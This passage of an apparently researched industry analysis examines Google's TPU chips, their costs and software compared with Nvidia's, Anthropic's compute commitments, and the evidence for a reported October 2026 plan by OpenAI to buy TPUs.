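Google would use TPU 8i for inference because of its memory, even though it calculates more slowly than TPU 8t. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion bytes of weights, TPU 8i could read all the weights 86 times a second, and TPU 8t 65 times. These rates are also the most tokens per second each chip could give a single user. TPU 8i's larger on-chip memory also lets it keep more of the KV cache close to the arithmetic units during a long conversation.

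The improvement over Ironwood, the previous generation, is probably smaller than the headline figure. Google Cloud says a group of linked TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood group. A group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, each performing 12.6 quadrillion operations per second, performs 121 quintillion, or 2.8 times Ironwood's 42.5 quintillion. But TPU 8t is Google's first chip with built-in support for 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed, so the Ironwood figure must be for longer numbers. If it is for 8-bit numbers, each new chip is only about 1.4 times as fast at the same precision. Models can often use 4-bit numbers for inference without much loss of quality, but training with them is harder.

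Nvidia's chips are still individually stronger than Google's. Tom's Hardware concluded that TPU 8 trails Nvidia and AMD in raw specifications. TPU 8i has as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's GB300, but Nvidia has since begun shipping the newer Vera Rubin. Google's advantage is that it can connect 9,600 training chips on one fast network, compared with Nvidia's 72. Google can also connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips over its data-center network, and it says its software can spread one training run over more than a million chips.

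Google also buys from Nvidia. Its head of AI hardware, Amin Vahdat, said at the April launch that Google would be among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google Cloud offers those systems alongside TPUs, reasoning that different workloads need different chips.

Google expected to offer the new TPUs to cloud customers before the end of 2026. In November, Google Cloud still listed both as "coming soon", along with two variants: TPU 8i Max, with twice the computing power and memory bandwidth of TPU 8i, and TPU 8tx, for inference on confidential data. Ironwood and Trillium were the newest TPUs generally available for rent.

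Even with its new chips, Google faces the same bottlenecks as other chip designers. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has joined Broadcom as a design partner and reportedly leads the work on TPU 8i. But TSMC makes both new TPUs, using the same family of 3-nanometer processes as for OpenAI's Jalapeño.

### From internal use to direct sales

Google started the TPU program in 2013, when it realized it would have to double the number of its data centers to use AI at any scale. Patel and colleagues date production to 2016. Until about 2023, Google used the chip mainly to run the recommendation models behind its search and advertising.

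Cloud customers could rent TPUs from 2018, but Google did little to make them attractive to outsiders. A couple of teams in the research lab at Meta, an early customer, used TPUs heavily from 2020 to 2023. But the software was unpleasant to work with, other teams did not adopt it, and Meta canceled the contracts in 2023.

OpenAI's rental of Google's TPUs became public in June 2025. Soon afterward, the company said it had no active plans to use TPUs in its products, which is compatible with the rental if the chips were for tests. In late November, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had still not deployed any TPUs, though they thought the threat of a switch had already won it better terms from Nvidia.

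Anthropic's order of up to one million TPUs, announced in October 2025, was the first large sale. Google had prepared for it by investing in Anthropic early, agreeing to hold no voting rights and to limit its stake to 15%. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4.5 models partly on TPUs and had hired people who had worked on the chips at Google. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic would rent 600,000 of the TPUs in Google's cloud and buy the other 400,000 as finished racks from Broadcom, which would put those chips in buildings that Google did not control.

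In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement with Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs that should start operating in 2027. Broadcom disclosed that about 3.5 GW of this will come through Broadcom, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reported that the new capacity adds to the gigawatt due in 2026, and that Broadcom will also design and supply future TPUs for Google through 2031. At Ironwood's rate of about one kilowatt per chip, 3.5 GW would power about 3.5 million chips, or fewer if newer chips draw more power.

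In the same month, Google began selling TPU systems directly to customers for their own data centers. Meta also returned to TPUs in 2026 with a new deal.

Buyers of Google's chips may struggle to find a company to host them. Patel and colleagues listed seven data-center and cloud companies that Nvidia has invested in, and argued that these companies have a strong reason not to install competing hardware. The seven include CoreWeave and Crusoe, which already work for OpenAI. Google's own expansion has been slow, partly because it could take Google up to three years to sign a first contract with a new data-center company. That left much of the hosting to Fluidstack and former cryptocurrency miners.

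Oracle could ease this problem. On October 27, 2026, it announced that it would offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027, adding capacity gradually. Deutscher described this as the first time Google has supplied the chips to another of the largest cloud companies. Oracle will connect the TPUs to each other with Google's links and to the rest of the data center with its own network. It also plans to offer Cerebras's machines and OpenAI's Jalapeño, so a customer could rent several alternatives to Nvidia from one provider.

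Neither Google nor Oracle has published how many TPUs Oracle will get. Oracle's offer gives Google access to Oracle's buildings and power, but any chips Google sends there come out of the same limited production.

### What Ironwood cost in 2025

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that, for Google, an Ironwood chip's total cost of ownership (TCO) was about 44% below that of a GB200 server, one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. TCO is the full cost of using a chip over its life, including purchase, power, housing and financing.

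Most of the difference comes from suppliers' profit margins. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which earns a high margin on the chip. Nvidia earns an even higher margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches, memory and cables. Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth were about 10% lower than the GB200's, so Google's saving for the same peak speed was closer to 38%.

Outside customers have to pay Google's margin too. Patel and colleagues assumed that Anthropic paid $1.60 per chip per hour, which by their estimate was up to about 30% less than the cost of a GB200 and 41% less than that of a GB300. Those percentages imply about $2.30 an hour for the GB200 and $2.70 for the GB300. They thought $1.60 was near the bottom of the range of TPU prices they had heard, because Anthropic ordered so many chips and could help Google improve them, so smaller customers would save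 less.

#### How much depends on the software

The value of an hour on a chip depends on how much work the chip does in that time. Engineers measure this as the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. The rest is lost to waiting for data and other overheads. Patel and colleagues assumed a share of 30% for the GB300 and thought Anthropic could reach 40% on Ironwood. They found that an Ironwood chip at $1.60 an hour would break even with a GB300 if Ironwood's share were 19%.

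The break-even point makes it possible to work out the cost for other shares:

| Share of peak speed reached on Ironwood | Cost of the same training work, compared with a GB300 at 30% |
|---|---|
| 15% | 27% higher |
| 19% | Equal |
| 30% | 37% lower |
| 40% | 52% lower |

The assumption of 40% therefore accounts for much of the largest saving. Patel and colleagues chose it partly because Anthropic employs experts who can write efficient code for TPUs. They also thought Nvidia and AMD advertise peak speeds that their chips cannot sustain, because the chips slow down when they draw too much power. In tests designed to maximize each chip's speed, Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak, Blackwell between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%. Google had little reason to exaggerate its chips' speed while it mainly used them itself, but now that it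 sells them, it has the same incentive to do so as Nvidia.

A benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, however, found that Trillium delivered a fifth of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the test used the open-source serving program vLLM, whose TPU version was only a couple of months old, and assumed Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which no large customer pays. Those are good reasons to set the result aside for Anthropic, but a small company that paid the list price and ran standard software might have got a result much closer to the benchmark's.

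#### The price of a chip

Patel and colleagues valued the 400,000 TPUs from Broadcom at about $10 billion in finished racks, which gives a purchase price of about $25,000 per chip. At that price, a rack of 64 would cost $1.6 million. They valued the rental contract for the other 600,000 TPUs at $42 billion, which matches five years at $1.60 per chip per hour.

Huang's figures for the Ohio campus imply a price of $100,000 to $133,000 for each Nvidia GPU and its share of the system, four to five times as much as an Ironwood chip. But the Ohio systems will be at least a generation newer than the ones Patel and colleagues compared. Each GPU will do far more work than an Ironwood chip, so the two differ much less in value for money than in price.

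None of these estimates covers the chips that Google and Nvidia launched in 2026. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in training, and TPU 8i up to 1.8 times in inference. These figures compare Google's new chips only with its old one, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin has also improved on Blackwell, so the savings from 2025 may have grown or shrunk.

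### Moving code from Nvidia's chips to Google's

Most developers build AI models with PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that Meta created in 2016. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that, by some accounts, more than 85% of AI applications use it. Meta designed PyTorch around Nvidia's GPUs, which most researchers already used. Google's teams preferred their own toolkit, JAX, and for years supported it much better than PyTorch on TPUs.

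The older way of running PyTorch on a TPU collected many operations and compiled them into instructions for the chip as one batch, rather than executing each line of code as it came. Developers who were used to seeing each result immediately had trouble finding their mistakes. They also had to learn special commands for dividing a model among chips, because the system did not support PyTorch's standard ones.

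Google began replacing this system in October 2025. Patel and colleagues thought it did so mainly for Meta, which wanted TPUs but did not want to switch to JAX. Google released a preview in April 2026 and the finished software, TorchTPU, as open source on October 20. TorchTPU lets developers run existing PyTorch programs on TPUs after changing a few settings, such as the type of chip.

TorchTPU helps much more with some layers of an AI system than with others:

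| Layer | What it does | What remains to be done with TorchTPU |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Describes the model's calculations in PyTorch | A few changes to settings |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations as fast as one kind of chip allows | Replacing any kernels that the company wrote in CUDA |
| Communication | Divides the model among chips and moves data between them | Tuning for the TPU's different network |
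| Serving software | Groups users' requests and manages memory | Moving to Google's versions of vLLM or SGLang, or adapting a private system |

Kernels are the most difficult of these. A kernel is a short program that performs one operation, such as comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Engineers adapt it to the memory sizes and timing of a particular chip. A kernel written in CUDA contains instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, so it does not run on a TPU. Google offers its own language, Pallas, for writing the replacement.

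A replacement kernel sometimes has to use a different method. The usual GPU kernel for a mixture-of-experts model first sorts the tokens by the part of the model that will process them, but TPUs are slow at sorting. Google's engineers wrote a kernel that avoids sorting and moves data while the chip is calculating. One of the engineers reported that it ran three to four times as fast as the existing kernels, which already worked correctly.

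A program that runs on a TPU without being tuned for it can therefore still cost more than it would on an Nvidia GPU. By Patel and colleagues' figures, a customer has to reach 19% of Ironwood's peak speed before it saves anything on training. TorchTPU makes it easier to start using TPUs, but any saving depends on tuning the program afterward.

Some of Google's tools were also closed to outsiders in late 2025, including the program that coordinates training across several groups of TPUs. When code failed inside one of these tools, the customer's engineers could not look for the cause. Google has since released more of its software, although Wheatley's account of the TorchTPU launch does not mention the coordination program.

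TorchTPU is probably worth more to a company with ordinary PyTorch code than to OpenAI. A frontier developer has written many of its own kernels and much of its own serving software, and that code still needs work. But OpenAI has the engineers to do it, and its coding agent, Codex, has already adapted open-weight models to Jalapeño in two months.

Nvidia's software advantage over other chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, is also shrinking. In the same week as Google's release, Amazon announced TorchNeuron, which does a similar job for Trainium. Amazon also contributed code that makes several features of PyTorch itself less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs.

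### Too few TPUs

By October 2026, companies found TPUs harder to get than to program. Even some Google researchers had to wait for access.

Anthropic, a large customer, now reserves its chips years ahead. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies submit before selling shares to the public. In an amended version a week later, it disclosed that it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, put this at about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less, it must pay the difference.

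The first version of the filing had a lower minimum, about $114.5 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The companies kept amending the contract through October, and the increase of almost $7 billion presumably reflects the latest changes.

Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU computing for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which it expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. It left this sum out of its table of obligations because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and how it is used. Much of this capacity will probably use chips that Google has not announced yet, an uncertainty Anthropic is accepting to reserve future supply.

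#### Suppliers that lend to their customer

Google and Broadcom are helping to pay for these orders. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more, partly depending on Anthropic's revenue. Critics accused Nvidia and OpenAI of circular financing, and the same charge applies here because Anthropic will pay much of the money back to Google for computing.

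Broadcom contributes in a more unusual way, by letting Anthropic defer rent on equipment, almost certainly racks of TPUs. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes rent every quarter, which Anthropic can pay with up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and let the note run for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

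Anthropic can use the chips while keeping its cash for other purposes. Broadcom earns interest but has to wait for its money, and it would lose a great deal if Anthropic failed. If Broadcom expected trouble finding customers who pay in cash, it would be unlikely to offer such terms unless it also saw Anthropic as a safe borrower. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

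The first version of the filing left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, so journalists had to add them up. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the total in its title, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. The amended filing gave a total of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure from all suppliers.

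Even so, Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. It also agreed to rent Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI. Once all of that capacity is delivered, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, more than twice the average annual minimum Anthropic owes Google.

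These purchases are evidence of a general shortage, not only a shortage of TPUs. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in one quarter, and hardly any supplier could have expanded that fast. But Anthropic knows how to use TPUs as well as any company outside Google, and they were probably cheaper for it than Nvidia's chips, so it would have had good reason to take more if Google could have supplied them at short notice.

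The shortage could ease if demand for AI falls. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, as Kahn pointed out, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers, so it might try to pass on some of its TPU capacity to other companies. Nothing in its third-quarter results suggests this will happen soon.

Google's cloud sales grew 103% in the third quarter of 2026. Its parent, Alphabet, expects most of the revenue from selling TPU systems to arrive in 2027, which suggests it will deliver relatively few before then. A new buyer in late October 2026 would also have had to compete for them with Anthropic, Meta, Oracle and Google itself.

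## The October 2026 report that OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips

The reports that OpenAI plans to buy Google's TPUs rely on very few people. On October 27, 2026, The Information reported the plan, citing one person familiar with the matter, but could not learn the price or other details. Bloomberg followed within a day, also citing one person, who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. That person said the final terms of any deal were not yet known.

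### How good the sourcing is

Two outlets with one source each are perhaps only slightly better evidence than one outlet, because the same person may have talked to both. Most of the other coverage added no evidence. Reuters relayed The Information's story, and Constantin noted that The Next Web had not verified it. In China, 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026) gave the same account and the same single source as Bloomberg.

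OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and Reuters. Google declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not immediately respond to Reuters, which had asked outside business hours. In 2025, after reports that it was renting Google's TPUs, OpenAI said it had no active plans to use the chips in its products. It made no such statement to either outlet in October 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the plan is real, since companies in private talks usually decline to comment however the talks are going.

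The 2025 episode is also a reason for caution. According to The Decoder's summary, The Information reported then that OpenAI had started using TPUs to run ChatGPT and other products. Five months later, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had still not deployed any. The 2025 story was probably right about the rental but premature in saying that OpenAI was already using the chips. The 2026 story could likewise be right about OpenAI's intentions even if OpenAI never buys the chips. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI came to nothing even though both companies had announced it publicly.

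People who disclose private talks often have a motive. The story appeared the day before Google's parent, Alphabet, published its quarterly results, when Alphabet would have welcomed news of a famous new customer. OpenAI might have wanted to show Nvidia that it could buy chips elsewhere. Either motive could have led a source to make a tentative plan sound more settled than it was, though neither would make the story false.

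### Did OpenAI half-confirm the plan?

Some later articles reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the plan. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post of October 29, that OpenAI "said it plans to buy" the chips. LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), published on November 2, said OpenAI had confirmed "à demi-mot" (by hints) that it would put TPUs in the data centers dedicated to its AI.

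Parekh's wording is wrong if it refers to the October reports, because they attributed the plan to unnamed people and OpenAI declined to comment. LeMagIT's claim of a hint is harder to rule out, since the word is vague and OpenAI could have given one between October 28 and November 2. But no public statement by OpenAI appears to support the claim. LeMagIT may have been thinking of a job listing, which Parekh also describes, or of Oracle's announcement that it would offer TPUs. Both are evidence about OpenAI's plans, but the job listing does not confirm a purchase.

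As of December 5, 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a purchase. Parekh quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as speaking on October 28 of "strong demand for our TPU systems across a wide range of customers", but Pichai named no customer in that remark.

### The missing terms

Almost everything that would show how important the purchase is remains unknown:

| Term | What is public | What related evidence suggests |
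|---|---|---|
| Contract | Private discussions, with no reported signature | OpenAI may still change or drop the plan |
| Number of chips | Nothing | Anthropic's first large order was for up to a million |
| Generation | Nothing | Ironwood or one of four eighth-generation systems |
| Price | Nothing | About $25,000 per Ironwood chip in finished racks in 2025 |
| Delivery date | Nothing | Probably 2027 or later |
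| Location and operator | Nothing | Several possible sites, most of which other companies would run |

The number of chips matters most, and the October reports are equally compatible with 10,000 for a serious trial and a million for a large share of OpenAI's work. At the 2025 estimate of $25,000 per Ironwood chip, the trial would cost $250 million and the large order $25 billion. At about one kilowatt per chip, the trial would need about 10 MW of power and the large order about 1 GW.

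OpenAI has more Google chips to choose from than it did in October. Google announced the TPU 8t and 8i in April, and *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) added two more systems on November 9. A buyer that mainly wants to serve users would probably prefer the 8i or 8i Max, while one that wants to train a frontier model would prefer the 8t.

A new order of any size is unlikely to bring OpenAI much capacity before the second half of 2027, because other customers signed first. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing TPU sales agreements in 2027, according to Reuters. OpenAI could get chips sooner if Google gave it priority or another customer gave up some of its chips.

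### The job listing and Oracle's announcement

Parekh describes an OpenAI vacancy for an engineer to lead the work of making its best models run efficiently on TPUs, for both training and inference. Parekh takes this as a sign of a whole team rather than a trial. One vacancy doesn't prove there is a team, but companies rarely hire someone to lead work that nobody else will do.

If Parekh describes the listing accurately, its mention of training suggests that OpenAI is now considering TPUs for a wider range of work than in 2025, when it rented them to lower the cost of inference, according to The Decoder. Training on TPUs takes months of tuning and large blocks of linked chips. OpenAI would have little reason to prepare its models for that if it only wanted spare capacity for answering users or a threat to use against Nvidia.

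It is weaker evidence of a purchase, because OpenAI would need the same engineer if it rented the chips. OpenAI also recruits people to test hardware that it may never order in quantity. The role in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Accelerators* involves evaluating new computing platforms and getting them running for large-scale training and inference. *Software Engineer, GPT Infrastructure* describes a team that wants to prepare OpenAI's workloads for new accelerators without having to port and tune them separately for each one. If that team succeeds, adding TPUs will take less work, and OpenAI could reasonably buy a modest number to see how they perform.

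Oracle's announcement is a different kind of evidence. On October 27, the day of The Information's story, Oracle (2026) and Google announced that TPUs would be available in Oracle's cloud. Parekh, citing The Information, adds that Oracle is buying the chips for use by large customers it shares with Google. OpenAI fits that description well, since it rents from both companies and is the customer for Oracle's largest AI contract. According to Deutscher, Oracle also announced that day that its customers will be able to use its business applications through ChatGPT.

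Still, Google and Oracle had reasons other than OpenAI to make this agreement. Google says demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can host, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Oracle is adding several kinds of accelerators, including some from SambaNova, a smaller maker of inference chips. Neither company has named the shared customers. The announcement shows that Google will supply chips for a competitor's data centers and that Oracle, OpenAI's main data center provider, is preparing to run them. This removes two obstacles to the reported plan, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has agreed to anything.

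The evidence makes it likely that OpenAI wants to use TPUs on a larger scale than in 2025. It is less clear that OpenAI will own them, and there is no good evidence of how many it wants.

### Where the chips could go

OpenAI has staff to handle almost any arrangement for computing capacity. Its job listing *GPT Infrastructure Lead* describes building capacity both in its own data centers and with partners. Another listing says those it works with include large cloud companies, landlords and other outside operators. Buildings, electricity and existing contracts limit its options.

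#### OpenAI's own sites

Putting the chips in buildings that OpenAI leases for itself would give it the most control. OpenAI would have to pay for the racks, and it would have to connect and repair them and learn to run Google's network of optical switches, or hire a company to do that work. The Ohio campus is its largest planned site, but Nvidia's exclusivity there rules out TPUs unless one of the undisclosed exceptions applies.

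The SB Energy site in Milam County, Texas, is a more realistic candidate. OpenAI was reportedly in talks in December to install about 300 MW of its Jalapeño chips there. At Epoch AI's ratios, the site's planned 1.2 GW would support 0.86 to 1 GW of equipment, leaving more than 0.5 GW for other chips. Nvidia is becoming a shareholder in SB Energy and would presumably prefer its own systems there, but the Jalapeño talks suggest it cannot or does not insist on this.

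Milam County's completion date is a problem. Epoch AI projected in April that the site would not be complete until the end of 2028, and chips lose value in storage. If OpenAI bought 100,000 TPUs for $2.5 billion and they had a useful life of five years, each six months in storage would waste about $250 million. OpenAI would have to time the delivery to match the opening of the first buildings or put the chips somewhere else.

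#### Oracle's data centers

Oracle will have TPUs running from 2027, and it already operates most of the large sites that serve OpenAI. The eight buildings in Abilene are full of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, but Oracle's other Stargate sites are still under construction. Oracle planned those sites around Nvidia's chips but could change some of the later buildings to hold TPUs. It would have to adapt the racks' power, cooling and network connections, and OpenAI would have to agree to use fewer Nvidia GPUs there than planned.

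This location seems to contradict the October reports, because if Oracle buys the TPUs and rents them to OpenAI, OpenAI is not buying them. Both could be correct if OpenAI buys the TPUs, or pays Oracle for them in advance, and Oracle houses and runs them. Oracle said in September that its customers increasingly pay for the chips themselves, according to *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* (Nellis, 2026).

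Oracle's budget makes such an arrangement plausible. Nellis reports that Oracle kept its capital spending target for fiscal 2027 at about $90 billion to $95 billion while agreeing to expand to "multi-gigawatt scale" with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that Nvidia takes in up to $40 billion per gigawatt from those systems, so two gigawatts would cost Oracle as much as $80 billion, most of a year's budget. Oracle can spread the cost over several years, and much of it will fall after the fiscal year ends in May 2027. Oracle still has good reason to want somebody else to pay for the TPUs, and it has not disclosed how it will finance them.

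This also means that Oracle's TPUs and OpenAI's TPUs may be the same chips, with Oracle renting them to OpenAI. Adding the two orders together risks counting them twice.

#### A neocloud

OpenAI could copy Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack, which installs and maintains racks that Anthropic has bought. OpenAI has already been looking for facilities of 20 to 30 MW while its larger projects are unfinished. At about one kilowatt per chip, a facility of that size could hold 20,000 to 30,000 Ironwood TPUs. That would be enough to run many copies of a large model, but not enough for the biggest training runs.

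The choice of neoclouds is narrow. TensorWave uses only AMD's chips, and Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Crusoe. Fluidstack has the most relevant experience, but Anthropic has already taken much of its capacity. A new site would also need lenders, and Google's credit backstop reassured Fluidstack's. If Google did the same for a site that served OpenAI, it would be risking its own money on a competitor's survival. OpenAI could avoid the need for a backstop by paying for more of the project upfront.

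#### Google's data centers

OpenAI could start soonest in Google's own data centers, where it already rents capacity and the machines and staff are in place. This would be a purchase only in the loose sense that companies "buy" cloud services. The Information and Bloomberg both wrote that OpenAI plans to buy chips, which more naturally suggests an actual purchase than a larger rental contract, but a source who did not know the terms could have confused the two.

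Google also has less reason to want this. Its capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than double the amount a year earlier, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was negative, according to Parekh. Google avoids part of that spending when a customer supplies its own building and electricity.

A large order seems most likely to go to Oracle's data centers, and a small one to a neocloud. OpenAI's own sites are a poor fit unless it is willing to wait until 2028.

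### Selling to a competitor and buying from one

A sale to OpenAI would help Google turn its chips into a business that does not depend on its own cloud. Google would also get the money on delivery rather than over years of rent. OpenAI is among Nvidia's largest customers, so other companies might take its choice as a sign that TPUs are safe to adopt.

ARPU's *Google and OpenAI Are Frenemies Now* discussed the obvious objection that Google was helping a rival when OpenAI began renting from its cloud in 2025. Under the heading "Arming the Enemy", it called ChatGPT the most direct threat to Google's dominance of search and compared the deal to Ford buying engines from General Motors. It also quoted the bank Scotiabank, which thought the two companies were willing to overlook their rivalry because demand for computing was so large, though that doesn't establish whether the deal is wise for Google.

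How much the sale would help OpenAI depends on what OpenAI would do without the chips. Suppose Google has 100,000 TPUs to spare. If OpenAI can get the same computing power from Nvidia or AMD on similar terms, refusing to sell would cost Google $2.5 billion in sales and barely slow OpenAI down. If other suppliers have sold out, the TPUs would let OpenAI train or serve models that it otherwise could not, so the sale would earn Google $2.5 billion but strengthen a competitor.

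Late 2026 looks more like the second case, because accelerators are scarce across the industry. But 100,000 chips would draw only about 100 MW, an eighth to a sixth of what was running in Abilene in November. A sale of that size would not change the competition much. A sale of a million chips would, and Google would have to take most of them from Gemini, its cloud customers or future production.

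Google already supplies chips to another competitor, Anthropic, on a much larger scale, but it owns shares in Anthropic and so gets back part of whatever Anthropic gains from them. Google has no reported stake in OpenAI, and a stronger OpenAI could take customers from both Gemini and Claude. Google might therefore want to charge OpenAI more than Anthropic, or might make it wait longer for chips.

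OpenAI would mainly gain capacity that it could not get as quickly elsewhere. Bloomberg presents the plan as part of an effort to add processing power quickly. 财联社 mentions rising inference costs and the danger of relying on a single supplier. Any savings are uncertain, because the estimates for Anthropic assume a large discount and engineers who know TPUs well. OpenAI's engineers would also have to support TPUs as a sixth kind of accelerator, after those from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras, Amazon and OpenAI itself.

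The risk for OpenAI is that it would depend on a competitor for software updates, spare parts and its next order, although Google could not take back chips that OpenAI had bought and installed. In 2025, Google did not let OpenAI rent its most powerful TPUs, according to The Decoder, and a Google Cloud employee confirmed the restriction. If Google restricted sales in the same way, OpenAI might get Ironwood while Google used the newer TPU 8t. Google would also learn roughly how much computing power OpenAI was adding and when, and OpenAI might have to reveal something about its models to get help tuning them.

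Google's agreement with Oracle may reduce the risk that OpenAI gets only older chips. Parekh writes that Oracle will offer both TPU 8t and TPU 8i. EconoTimes reported that the companies had not disclosed the models, but Parekh cites Oracle's own announcement and is probably right. If so, Google is now letting a competitor's cloud rent out its newest generation of chips, which would make it harder to keep them from OpenAI, Oracle's largest AI customer. Google could still limit how many Oracle gets.

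Broadcom should profit in most cases, because it works on both the TPU and Jalapeño. Nvidia would lose some future sales to OpenAI, but while its chips are scarce it can probably sell the same GPUs to other customers.

### Would the chips pay for themselves?

LeMagIT called the purchase questionable. In its view, OpenAI wants more computing time to resell online, which is a risky way to make a profit. "Resell" reasonably describes much of OpenAI's business. OpenAI pays for chips by the year and sells their output by subscription or by the token, so it loses money on every chip that sits idle or serves users who pay too little.

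The earlier comparison of buying and renting shows roughly how large this risk is. It put an owner's costs at about $40,000 per Ironwood chip over five years, before staff, repairs and interest. A customer renting at $1.60 an hour would spend the same amount on 25,000 hours, or 57% of the five years. If OpenAI used its chips less than 57% of the time, renting them only when needed would have cost less. The break-even point is higher if staff and interest are included, or if a much better chip makes Ironwood uncompetitive after three years.

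In practice, nobody offers a large customer that kind of flexibility at $1.60 an hour. The low price comes with a long contract, and the customer pays for idle hours too. LeMagIT's doubt applies to any long commitment, and OpenAI has already made far larger ones to Oracle and Microsoft.

Parekh counts about $400 billion in planned Anthropic computing costs tied to Google's chips, including $161.2 billion for five-year leases on TPU systems through Broadcom. Anthropic has trained and served its models on TPUs for years, and it evidently expects to earn more from them than they cost. The total somewhat overstates its TPU spending because it includes Anthropic's entire contract with Google's cloud, which may cover other services. Anthropic could also be wrong about future demand. Its software already runs well on TPUs, so its costs are a poor guide to OpenAI's in the first year or two.

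A better reply is that OpenAI will probably need the capacity from someone. If it does, and it doesn't buy TPUs, it must buy another company's accelerators, often at a higher price, or run short. Running short can be expensive, as Anthropic's short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 showed. Buying TPUs then adds little risk to OpenAI's existing bet on growing demand, and may lower the cost of that bet. The reply fails if OpenAI's existing contracts cover all the computing power it can sell, because even cheap chips would then be surplus.

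## How much computing power OpenAI needs and when it arrives

Whether OpenAI needs Google's chips depends on how much computing power it has already ordered and when that will arrive. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (August 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, named ten companies that supply its chips, clouds, buildings or energy. She did not name Google, although OpenAI had rented computing power from Google's cloud since 2025. The table covers those ten companies, along with TensorWave, Google and a new site in Georgia, as of early December 2026.

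| Supplier | Layer | Size | Firm or optional | First delivery | Running by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud | $250 billion, no gigawatts given | Signed contract | Already delivering | Not disclosed |
| Oracle | Site and cloud | Up to 4.5 GW, plus Abilene | Signed contract | Already delivering | 0.62 to 0.82 GW in Abilene |
| Amazon, November 2025 | Cloud | $38 billion, perhaps 0.4 GW | Signed contract | November 2025 | Not disclosed, all due by the end of 2026 |
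| Amazon, February 2026 | Chip and cloud | 2 GW of Trainium | Signed contract | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | Cloud | $22.4 billion, no gigawatts given | Signed contracts | Already delivering | Not disclosed |
| Cerebras | Chip and cloud | 0.75 GW | Signed contract, with an option on 1.25 GW more | 2026 | Not disclosed, 0.25 GW due in 2026 |
| TensorWave | Cloud | 0.46 GW | Signed contract | First half of 2027 | None |
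| SB Energy (SoftBank), Ohio | Site | 8 GW of equipment | Signed lease that depends on permits and financing | 2028 | None |
| SB Energy (SoftBank), Milam County, Texas | Site | 1.2 GW of site power | Under construction | By the end of 2028 | None reported |
| Project Camellia, Georgia | Site | 3.2 GW | Planned | Unclear | None |
| Nvidia | Chip | About 12 GW through 2030, perhaps 16 GW | Partly contracts, partly plans | Already delivering | Most of the capacity in the cloud rows |
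| AMD | Chip | 6 GW | First 1 GW binding | Late 2026 | First racks |
| Broadcom | Chip | Usually put at 10 GW | No published commitment | Promised by the end of 2026 | None announced |
| Google, cloud rental | Cloud | Not disclosed | Signed contract | 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Google, reported chip purchase | Chip | | No reported contract | | |

*OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, July 2026) put the cost of the Georgia campus at $30 billion, which probably covers the buildings but not the computers. Epoch AI estimates that construction and land cost $12 billion per gigawatt of equipment. At that rate, they would cost $27 billion to $32 billion for a site with 3.2 GW of total power. Servers and networks would cost another $60 billion to $70 billion.

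### Why the gigawatts cannot be added up

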